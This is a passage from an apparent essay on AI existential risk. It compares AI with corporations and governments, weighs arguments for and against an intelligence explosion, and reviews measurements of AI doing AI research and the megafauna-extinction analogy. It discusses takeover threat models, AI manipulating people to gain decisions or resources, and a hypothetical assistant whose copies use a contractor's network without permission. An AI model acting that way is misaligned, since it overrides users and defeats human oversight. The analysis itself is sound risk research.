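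Another critic of Grace thought that rival AIs could cooperate much more closely than rival companies. If one AI tries to maximise U₁ and another U₂, they could build a successor that maximises a weighted mixture, wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, and hand control to it. Companies merge too, but then spend years trying to get their staff to work together. The critic's opponent in the discussion replied that a large neural network may understand itself no better than we understand it, so neither AI could be sure that the successor would maximise the agreed mixture. If that is right, AI systems would have their own alignment problem, which might restrain them for a while.

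### Slow organisations and fast machines

Corporations also act slowly, which Miles thinks does much to keep them under government control. Regulators, journalists and competitors usually have time to respond.

AI systems in 2026 largely lack this restraint. They read, write and program much faster than people do, and they can take many actions in a row without waiting for approval. They still have to wait for laboratory results, building work and court decisions, so the difference is greatest in work done entirely on computers.

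*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that the law has dealt for centuries with harm from corporations and governments, which also have superhuman abilities. But legislators did not write today's laws for machines that act at superhuman speed and scale. Billions of AI agents could each obey the law while rapidly making small decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together.

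Much simpler software has already caused this kind of trouble. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, before most people could react. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. Built-in delays can therefore give people some time to react, but people have to set them up before the emergency.

### Employees that can copy themselves

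A company that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find and hire that person, or spend years training someone. The owner of an AI system can run another copy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions an existing system, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 subordinate agents on one task. This limit therefore already doesn't apply to AI systems, although somebody has to pay for the computing power each copy needs.

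Copying also makes it harder for the law to hold anyone responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant in 2030 that offers to speed up a household's slow internet connection. Once the user agrees, it launches seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. FBI agents later arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision. A company is much easier to find and punish because it has a legal name and property that a court can seize. In Delaware, where many American companies register, its directors must also be human.

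A staff made up of copies of one AI system may also be less likely to block a bad plan than a staff of people with different consciences. Suppose an illegal plan needs ten officials to cooperate, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten will cooperate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If ten copies with the same 80 per cent chance held those posts and always reacted alike, the chance would be 80 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because officials influence one another and copies don't always give the same answer.

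### Too disorganised to be dangerous

Corporations and states may also be safer than AI because their members often work against each other. In the forum discussion *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, one participant described corporations and states as full of competing factions that fail to coordinate, and expected AI to be much better organised.

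Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent AI systems are when they go wrong. They gave each system the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in the same way every time, like a clock that is always ten minutes slow. Variance is a tendency to be wrong in different ways, like a clock that is fast one day and slow the next. A system with a misaligned goal should show bias, because it keeps pushing towards the same wrong result. The researchers measured incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

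The systems answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software and responded to questions about AI safety. The longer they spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also report a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

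But their measure is a proportion, so it is not a full guide to danger. Suppose a better model reduces bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3. The incoherent share of its error rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but its total error falls from 16 to 4. It is more reliable in both respects and could carry out a long plan more successfully. The tests also used models from 2025, and newer ones can stay on course through much longer tasks. Incoherence still restrains AI systems somewhat in 2026, but the restraint is weakening.

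Grace thinks that buyers may not want perfectly coherent AI, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. The researchers who answered her point by point doubted that this preference would make AI safer when the task was difficult enough. They argued that an AI that reliably achieves something all of humanity has failed to achieve must have found a method nobody else found, and they feared that many such methods would involve gathering resources or manipulating people. An AI could use these methods without being coherent in general.

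### Governments are a worse precedent

Another reply to Grace pointed out that governments are more powerful than any company. If the most powerful AI systems pose the greatest risk, governments are a better comparison than companies.

Their record is much less comforting. Governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times. They have also killed people on an enormous scale. Nazi Germany murdered six million Jews with the help of clerks, railway staff and police, so having people inside an organisation doesn't guarantee that enough of them will refuse to take part.

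Corporations may owe their better record partly to governments, which would never allow a company to keep its own nuclear arsenal. The reply suggested that companies might have behaved more like governments if nobody had been above them, and the East India Company is some evidence for this. It ruled much of India and by the early 1800s had an army of more than 200,000. In 1770 it kept collecting taxes in Bengal through a famine that probably killed more than a million people.

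This reverses part of Grace's inference. Her comparison counts against the basic argument because it seems to imply a disaster that corporations have not caused. Governments have caused several disasters of roughly that kind, though none has ended humanity. A nuclear war would resemble the sudden catastrophe in the argument's third step, and a totalitarian state resembles the gradual seizure of power. Organisations with more power and fewer restraints seem to have done more harm, as we would expect if the argument were broadly right.

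Only part of the inference is reversed, because no government has ever ruled everybody, and every empire so far has fallen or lost power. The reply considers it plausible, though not probable, that new technology would change this, and expresses uncertainty about whether the record of governments supports the argument for AI risk or undermines it. It makes a more limited point with a thought experiment about another Earth, where no organisation is larger than a family. If people there asked us whether creating larger ones was safe, telling them only about our corporations would be misleading.

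Governments also show that rivalry is unreliable protection. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with weapons that also threatened everyone else. If AI developers or their systems restrain one another in a similar way, this may prevent any one of them from taking over, but it may also make a war between them far more destructive.

### How much does survival prove?

Large corporations and modern states have existed for a few centuries, and humanity is still here. This rules out a very high yearly risk of extinction, but not a moderate one. If the risk each year is a constant p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, humanity would have only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 years, so its survival is good evidence against a risk that high. At 0.3 per cent a year, the chance would be 41 per cent, so survival is weak evidence against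 that risk, which would still amount to a 26 per cent chance of extinction every century.

The relevant record is also shorter than 300 years, because no government had nuclear weapons before 1945. Even if the risk were 1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 44 per cent chance of surviving the 81 years since then. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether AI could destroy humanity at some time over thousands of years, and they think states also pose a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe over that long a period.

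Counting the millions of corporations that have existed without destroying the world doesn't make the record much longer, because most were shops, farms and small factories that could never have done so. Their safety is little evidence that the most powerful organisations are safe, just as the safety of pocket calculators is little evidence that advanced AI is safe.

A further problem is that nobody could have recorded a fatal catastrophe. Imagine a thousand planets whose institutions each have a 50 per cent chance of destroying all life there within 300 years. Life will survive on about 500 of them, and historians on each will find that their institutions have never caused such a catastrophe. They would find the same thing if the risk had been 1 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can learn anything about the risk from their own survival. But it would clearly be a mistake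 to treat an unbroken record of survival like a record of safe flights, because people on the ground would have noticed a crash.

Disasters that leave survivors don't have this problem. Historians can count wars, famines, mass killings and nuclear false alarms, so these are a better guide to how dangerous institutions are. They suggest that governments are considerably more dangerous than our survival alone implies.

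### Two uses of the same comparison

Two years after her essay, Grace returned to corporations in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), which uses the comparison in two ways.

One of the ten arguments, about "competent non-aligned agents", is close to the basic argument for AI risk. Grace and Young object that corporations and other human groups seem to fit the same argument, so its supporters have to explain why such groups don't threaten humanity's survival. The fuller version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, lists this objection last among seven counterarguments and open questions, but doesn't answer it. It calls the whole argument "suggestive but not watertight".

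The comparison appears again as a reason for optimism in Grace and Young's reply to an argument about "loss of control via inferiority". The argument is that people will hand more and more decisions to AI because it decides better than they do, until humans no longer control the future. Grace and Young illustrate the danger with a child king, who has official power but is much less competent than his advisers. They answer that companies are also more competent than individual people, yet people avoid being at their mercy. People could likewise keep track of which AI systems deserve their trust and make the systems compete for users.

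This partly answers the question that the other entry leaves open, by suggesting why companies are safe. But customers rely on journalists, inspectors and courts to help control companies, and these are about as intelligent as the people they investigate. Companies also compete for customers because customers have money, most of which they earned by working. Neither condition is certain to hold with advanced AI.

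The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares humans training very capable AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults would apply, but the child would struggle to tell the honest applicants from those who only seemed honest. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, AI Impacts' fuller page on this argument, includes Cotra's comparison but doesn't mention companies as a reason for optimism. It says only that people don't generally seem to have lost power by owning far superior software. It also says that AI systems may use manipulation to take over decisions that nobody meant to give them. Competition between systems would do little to help users who couldn't tell when this was happening.

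## Has civilisation already had its intelligence explosion?

People would have much less chance of controlling an AI that improved faster than anyone could respond. I. J. Good predicted something like this when he described machines that design better machines. But civilisation has also used its best tools to make better ones for thousands of years, without an intelligence explosion. Some writers infer that AI will improve steadily too.

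### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, gave the best-known version in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a better brain achieves little by itself, because most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Someone born 10,000 years ago might have had as good a brain as anyone today, but probably spoke a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's suggestion that a scientist's own thinking may matter little more to a breakthrough than one transistor does to a chip.

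On this view, an AI with a superhuman brain would be in much the same position as a very clever person. People with exceptional IQs don't take over the world, and none of the billions of people who have ever lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet expected civilisation to build such an intelligence eventually, but he thought the resulting AI would be no more able than a person to design its successor alone.

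If so, civilisation is the only self-improving intelligence, and we can look at its record. In a later interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet offered science as a good model of what a self-improving AI would do. Science produces computers and the internet, which speed up science. Yet it uses exponentially more people, money and computing power to make roughly the same amount of progress in each period. Chollet says that counts of papers and patents, which people often use to argue that progress is exponential, only measure how many people are doing research. He prefers a study by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. The ratings showed no upward trend in physics, biology or medicine.

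Chollet explains this with an imaginary device whose engine pushes harder the faster it goes. Air resistance increases until the device stops accelerating, so it never reaches infinite speed. Without air, something else would eventually limit it, such as the speed of light. In science, the resistance comes from harder problems, longer training, more expensive equipment and the effort of keeping up with other researchers. Chollet calls this an intuition rather than a proof.

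The expert ratings are weak evidence for linear progress. Experts can say which of two discoveries matters more, but they struggle to say whether it matters ten times as much. They also know what a discovery from 1920 led to, but can only guess what one from last year will lead to.

### Intel, organisations and compilers

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam had made a similar argument in 2010, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam considers Intel a superhuman intelligence made of people and computers. It designs each generation of chips on computers that contain earlier ones. Faster chips run better simulations and let the design software take over more work from the hundreds of people on each project, so Intel's products directly improve Intel. Yet its percentage growth slowed as it got larger, as did Google's. Naam concluded that other forces usually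 limit this kind of feedback. He taught at Singularity University, but SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) quotes him as saying that there were good reasons to think a singularity, meaning runaway progress, was not close.

Vinding adds that Intel is a tiny part of the economy it depends on. Even if a million times as many agents suddenly started working on better software, a lack of hardware and energy would soon hold back progress. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is much the same as asking whether the whole economy can.

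In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring the strength of Intel's loop by asking how much longer the next generation of chips would take if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. A long delay would mean that better chips greatly speed up chip design. But even a strong loop would not make the engineers themselves think faster, which is an important limit.

Suppose instead that the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, and that the first doubling of speed took them 18 months. They would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in 9 months, and the one after in 4.5. The total, 18 + 9 + 4.5 + …, never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are. This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought and that nobody has to wait for a factory. Neither assumption is realistic, but the example shows why progress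 could be very different from Intel's if each improvement also made the designers faster.

The forum post about organisations that improve themselves, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, led to a similar dispute. One reader replied that organisations are very unlike AI and suffer from severe diminishing returns. Another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." A third pointed out that diminishing returns have been common throughout history, including in the centuries when humanity advanced most. Diminishing returns mean only that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, so total progress can still be exponential if effort grows fast enough. Modern humanity is so far ahead of hunter-gatherers that it might as well have been through a singularity.

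Chiang also thinks the self-improvement loop happens at the level of civilisation. In his 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he uses the example of compilers, programs that translate human-written code into instructions a computer can follow. A compiler that produces efficient programs can make itself faster by translating its own code. But this works only once, and any further improvement requires someone to write a better compiler. Chiang argues that individuals likewise don't make themselves ever more intelligent, while humanity as a whole keeps inventing tools that help it invent more. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries, a critic of the essay, mostly agrees with the point about humanity.

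The compiler example is weaker now that AI systems can write compilers. Chiang's broader claim may still hold, since those systems learned from code that millions of people had written. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas expect any explosion to be "plural", spread across many people and machines. But the fact that civilisation improves itself doesn't rule out something else improving itself faster.

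### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He aimed to show only that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen.

Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists, partly because of a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so some methods work on many real problems. He gives the example of a rule for predicting a biased coin. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule soon does equally well whether the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the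 time or 7 per cent. But it would miss a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person would notice. People are more general than the rule, and something else could be more general than people.

Yudkowsky accepted that humans need culture but denied that a machine must depend on it in the same way. No one working alone, however gifted, could rediscover enough Go strategy to beat a professional who had studied centuries of games. AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than professionals in three days by playing against itself. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, whereas a chemist has to wait for reactions. The general AI systems of 2026 did need culture, since they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But this didn't make them slow, because they absorbed it far faster than any person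 could.

He also thought that clever people tell us little about how powerful intelligence can be, because even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. By Chollet's reasoning, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

Their disagreement about bottlenecks is harder to settle. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that would mean researchers had originally spent about 2 per cent of their time waiting for experiments. That seems low for AI research, where a large training run can take months. Yudkowsky expected the fast researchers to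 choose smaller experiments, which would help if those could answer the same questions. Even if waiting had taken 20 per cent of the time, progress would be almost five times as fast.

Chollet also argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky answered that the same argument would also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He thinks the growth of human ancestors' brains over the past few million years implies that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns.

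Perhaps his most important point is that knowledge can't be copied directly from one brain to another, so every newborn has to start learning from scratch. Civilisation can improve schools, books and computers, but it can't redesign human brains, which evolve very slowly. An AI system's knowledge is easy to copy, and researchers can change the system's design. Good's argument depends on improving the thing that does the improving. Civilisation has hardly been able to do that, so its record is a poor guide to what would happen if it could.

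Finally, Yudkowsky denied that progress has been linear, because the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed with Chollet about science in recent decades, but blamed bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single AI. However, avoiding bureaucracy would help an AI less if the easy discoveries are also running out, which seems likely.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, including the point that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people changed history. But he thinks science has been accelerating because its advances speed up further research. Physics led to better computers, for example, and computer simulations now help physicists. He also thinks simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery, though he expects better tools to matter more. Barak dislikes treating AI as a new species,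 but he wrote "I am with the alarmists" on the question of whether to worry about powerful technology that we can't fully predict.

### A simple model of self-improvement

A simple equation makes the dispute clearer. Let C be a system's capability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dC/dt = kC^p

Here k sets the overall speed, and p measures how much existing capability helps with further improvement. If p = 0, it doesn't help at all, and progress is linear. If p = 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential, with C = C₀e^(kt), where C₀ is the starting capability. For any other p, the solution is

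C^(1−p) = C₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

When p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and C becomes infinite at t = C₀^(1−p)/((p − 1)k). Nothing real becomes infinite, so in practice growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it.

The table follows five systems that all start by improving at 10 per cent a year.

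| p | First doubling | Doubling from 500 to 1,000 times the start | Total time to 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 5,000 years | 9,990 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 185 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 3 months | 19 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 4 days | Just under 10 years |

The first doublings are not very different, so a short record reveals little about p even though the later results are wildly different.

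Chollet believes that p is about 0 for civilisation and will be no higher for AI, though any value that stayed below 1 would rule out an explosion. Naam's evidence fits a value between 0 and 1, since Intel kept growing but at a falling percentage rate. Barak's argument requires p to be above 0. Yudkowsky's requires it to stay above 1 for long enough to carry AI far past humans, at least if he is predicting a literal explosion. A warning about AI doesn't require p to be above 1. If p were exactly 1 and capability doubled every two months, AI would still become a thousand times more capable in 20 months.

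The answer also depends on how we measure capability. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Chollet and Yudkowsky may likewise be partly describing the same history on different scales, Chollet by the importance of discoveries and Yudkowsky by the size of the economy. Switching scales in this way wouldn't hide a true explosion, however, because if the odds became infinite in finite time, so would the rating.

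Over the very long run, the world economy seems to have had a p above 1. It took thousands of years to double in the Stone Age, centuries in the Middle Ages and only a few decades in the twentieth century. One common explanation is that more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is actually a little over eight billion, because people started having fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. The economy's growth has not accelerated since about the 1960s.

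So civilisation may have had something like an intelligence explosion, a slow one that faded. With AI, a richer economy could again turn wealth into more workers by buying computers and running AI workers on them, whether or not people have more children. Crivello similarly says that once one AI surpasses humans, people could flip a switch and have a million more.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

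In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect p to stay above 1 for long. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to the further claim that it will then improve itself so fast that it soon becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Population growth shows how easily a rapid trend can flatten, so he wants strong evidence that AI's intelligence would keep growing through many rounds of self-improvement.

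He doubts that such evidence exists, because good ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking. A single slow step, such as building a factory, can hold up everything else. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. And in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

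Thorstad also criticises two arguments for an explosion. One comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who has argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement.

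Bostrom's argument fits the equation above more closely. In it, the rate of improvement equals the effort going into a system, weighted by quality, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the critique, points out that if effort is proportional to C and recalcitrance is constant, then p = 1 and growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/C, which gives p = 2. In his example, where people also keep contributing, capability doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

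Bostrom defended this assumption by pointing to the regular doubling of computing power, which he supposed had taken roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that, according to Bloom and colleagues, sustaining this doubling took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

This is a good criticism of Bostrom's evidence, but it doesn't by itself bring p below 1. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each one needed roughly 14 per cent more effort than the last. If machines did all the research, and doubling computing power doubled their output, effort would grow much faster than difficulty and p would be about 1.8. An explosion would only require each doubling to increase their output by a little over 14 per cent.

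The number of transistors on a leading chip increased 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The increase amounts to about 25 doublings. If computers became ten times better at research over that period, each doubling improved them by just under 10 per cent, and p would be slightly below 1. If they became a hundred times better, each doubling improved them by about 20 per cent, and p would be slightly above 1. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a small difference decides whether growth speeds up or slows down. These figures also leave out improvements in software, which AI can make without waiting for new chips.

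Others have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, considers the possibility that designing machines is like chess, with steeply diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after time T grows like T log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a forum post, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves its own software. Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if the returns to software research exceed a certain threshold. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of mental work to 100 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from less than a year to more than 12.

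Thorstad has shown that a sustained explosion is far from certain, but not that it is very unlikely, because he gives reasons for p to fall without estimating how far. An AI could also be hard to control without becoming a thousand times more intelligent than people. A few years of growth with p above 1 might be enough, even if physical limits ended it soon afterwards.

### AI research by AI

In 2017, Chollet and Yudkowsky could only argue about what AI would do if it were used in AI research. By 2026, AI was taking part in that research, and researchers had begun measuring its work.

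METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The best systems managed about an hour in March 2025. Public systems now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

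A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, had already calculated roughly that pace from METR's earlier data, up from about threefold per year before 2024. The doubling time had therefore fallen from about seven and a half months to under four, as it would if p were above 1. But over those years companies also spent much more on computing power and began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. The post predicted that progress would slow once this kind of training made up a sizable share of computing costs. By November the pace had neither slowed nor clearly increased.

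The measurements are becoming less certain. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, but the newest systems still failed relatively few. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* warns that AI companies treat popular tests as training goals, so scores can rise faster than general ability. A system with a 27-hour time horizon also isn't necessarily 27 times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, and it doesn't necessarily speed up research 27 times as much.

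OpenAI's figures are closer to the loop that Good described, because they come from its own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

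Even 46 per cent could have only a modest effect on the pace of research. Suppose that these tasks made up all of OpenAI's research, that people had to do them one after another, and that the agents finished their share instantly. The remaining 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. The effect could be smaller, because people choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could also be larger, because agents can do work that nobody would otherwise have time for.

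One of the strongest objections to an explosion is that experiments use scarce computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether AI could get more out of each experiment. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the system under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

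This counts against the idea that the supply of computing power puts a fixed limit on AI research. If the result held across a whole laboratory, choosing experiments better would help as much as having 2.3 times the computing power. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a year-long project may require kinds of judgement that the test doesn't measure. AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed without making each one finish sooner.

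Together with AI's recent solutions to famous open problems, these results refute Chollet's claim that AI is bound to be a narrow specialist. They also show that AI now contributes to its own improvement. We can't infer p from them, because computing power, spending and human effort were all increasing at the same time. In a better test, researchers would keep the computers and human staff fixed, let each new AI system help build the next, and measure whether the doublings came faster. If they did, self-improvement would be accelerating without outside help. If the doublings came more slowly, AI would still be improving itself, but in the way Chollet and Naam expected.

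## What does humanity's rise over other species say about what AI would need?

A human being is far more intelligent than any other animal, so other species have already met something like the superintelligence that people fear. Several writers treat the fate of those species as a warning about AI. How far the warning applies depends on how humans came to dominate other species, especially whether they did it through better brains or better societies.

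### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species. People are going to build machines with superhuman intelligence, he says, and will then have to keep power forever over machines more powerful than they are.

Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the NZ Herald traces the phrase to his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line of descent that led to humans. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Russell as saying that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Campanella's *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024) adds that people, unlike the gorillas' ancestors, would be creating their rivals on purpose. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, made a similar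 case in a statement for the US Senate, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. He argues that, by Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet people still endanger them.

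The example also counts against relying on Arbital's strict standard, which requires a superintelligence to match or beat everyone at every mental task. Humans dominate chimpanzees even though humans would fail that test against them.

### Fifty thousand years of extinctions

Gorillas are still alive, but many other large species died out as humans spread around the world. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) review these losses in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal with an average weight of a tonne or more, 46 died out. The 11 survivors include three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros and the common hippopotamus. Among all land mammals of 100 kg or more, they count 134 extinct species. Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more, while very few mammals under 10 kg disappeared anywhere.

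Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas they began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar's losses came about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago.

Populations of the surviving species also shrank. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the population histories of 139 living species from their genomes and finds that 91 per cent declined. It estimates that the total number and mass of large wild animals fell by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years.

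People with spears could do this because large animals breed slowly, so even a little hunting can be too much. If a herd of 100,000 would grow by 2 per cent a year without hunting, and hunters kill 3 per cent a year, it shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Over 50 years it would fall by about two-fifths, which might look like the result of a run of bad seasons. After 700 years, fewer than 100 animals would remain. The hunters would have to keep killing the same share as the animals became rare, but they might well do so if they lived mainly on other food and killed a mammoth whenever they met one.

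On this account, nobody planned the extinctions, and perhaps nobody noticed them. If the comparison with AI holds, a more capable AI could destroy humanity without hostility and without keeping track of what it was doing.

### How much was the climate's fault?

Researchers still disagree about how many of these extinctions people caused. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that 23 per cent attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 23 per cent mainly to the climate, and 20 per cent to both. A third named no main cause.

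The answer varies by field and by region. Papers in ecology journals blamed humans about twice as often as the climate, and papers in journals about the geology of the period did the reverse. Most archaeology papers named no main cause. Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic tended to blame the climate, while almost all studies of islands blamed humans.

Svenning and colleagues think the climate had little to do with the extinction of large animals. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe, yet large animals were not especially likely to die out in them. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many violent changes of climate, and vanished from both only in about the last 10,000 years. Fungi that grow on dung leave fewer spores in the soil when there are fewer large plant-eaters. In Australia these spores declined about 41,000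 years ago, when the climate was not changing much.

Other researchers reply that the Australian fossil record is too patchy to show that the extinctions came in a single wave. The last known fossils of some species are much older than the supposed wave, and in some regions other species lived alongside people for tens of thousands of years.

Islands provide the clearest evidence that people caused extinctions. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moas, survived every ice age and then disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival. Counting papers doesn't settle whether people or the climate were to blame, because many papers concern one species in one region, where the climate may really have been the cause. The comparison with AI requires only that people caused some extinctions without meaning to, and they clearly did.

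### The species that did well

Some animals prospered. The aurochs, the wild ox of Europe and Asia, is extinct, but its domesticated descendants, cattle, now number more than a billion. By one estimate, the total mass of large land mammals, counting people and livestock, is more than four times what it was before the extinctions. According to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, the estimate of mass before the extinctions is very uncertain, so the true increase could be much smaller. Either way, most of today's total is people and the animals they eat.

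Some wild species are also recovering. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, Europe's beaver and bison populations have each grown more than 160-fold and its wolf population about 19-fold, and they credit people's greater tolerance. This supports Russell's point better than the extinctions do, because even these recoveries come from a human decision that humans could reverse.

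Grace uses a different kind of example to argue that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule gnats, which even people don't control very well, and they have no obvious advantage over gnats in controlling their surroundings.

How an animal fared as humans rose depended less on its intelligence than on how fast it bred, whether people wanted its meat or land, and whether it was useful to them alive. Humans breed slowly, occupy a great deal of land and use a lot of energy, so they would be in a position more like that of mammoths than gnats if machines began competing with them for land and energy.

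### If ants had chosen our goals

The gorilla comparison leaves out that AI developers have some influence over what their systems pursue, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would want. Conitzer gives the weaker species such influence in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants have somehow made humans loyal to them, and writes a series of short memoirs by these humans. Loyalty here means doing what the ants want in the ants' own terms, not what humans think would be good for ants.

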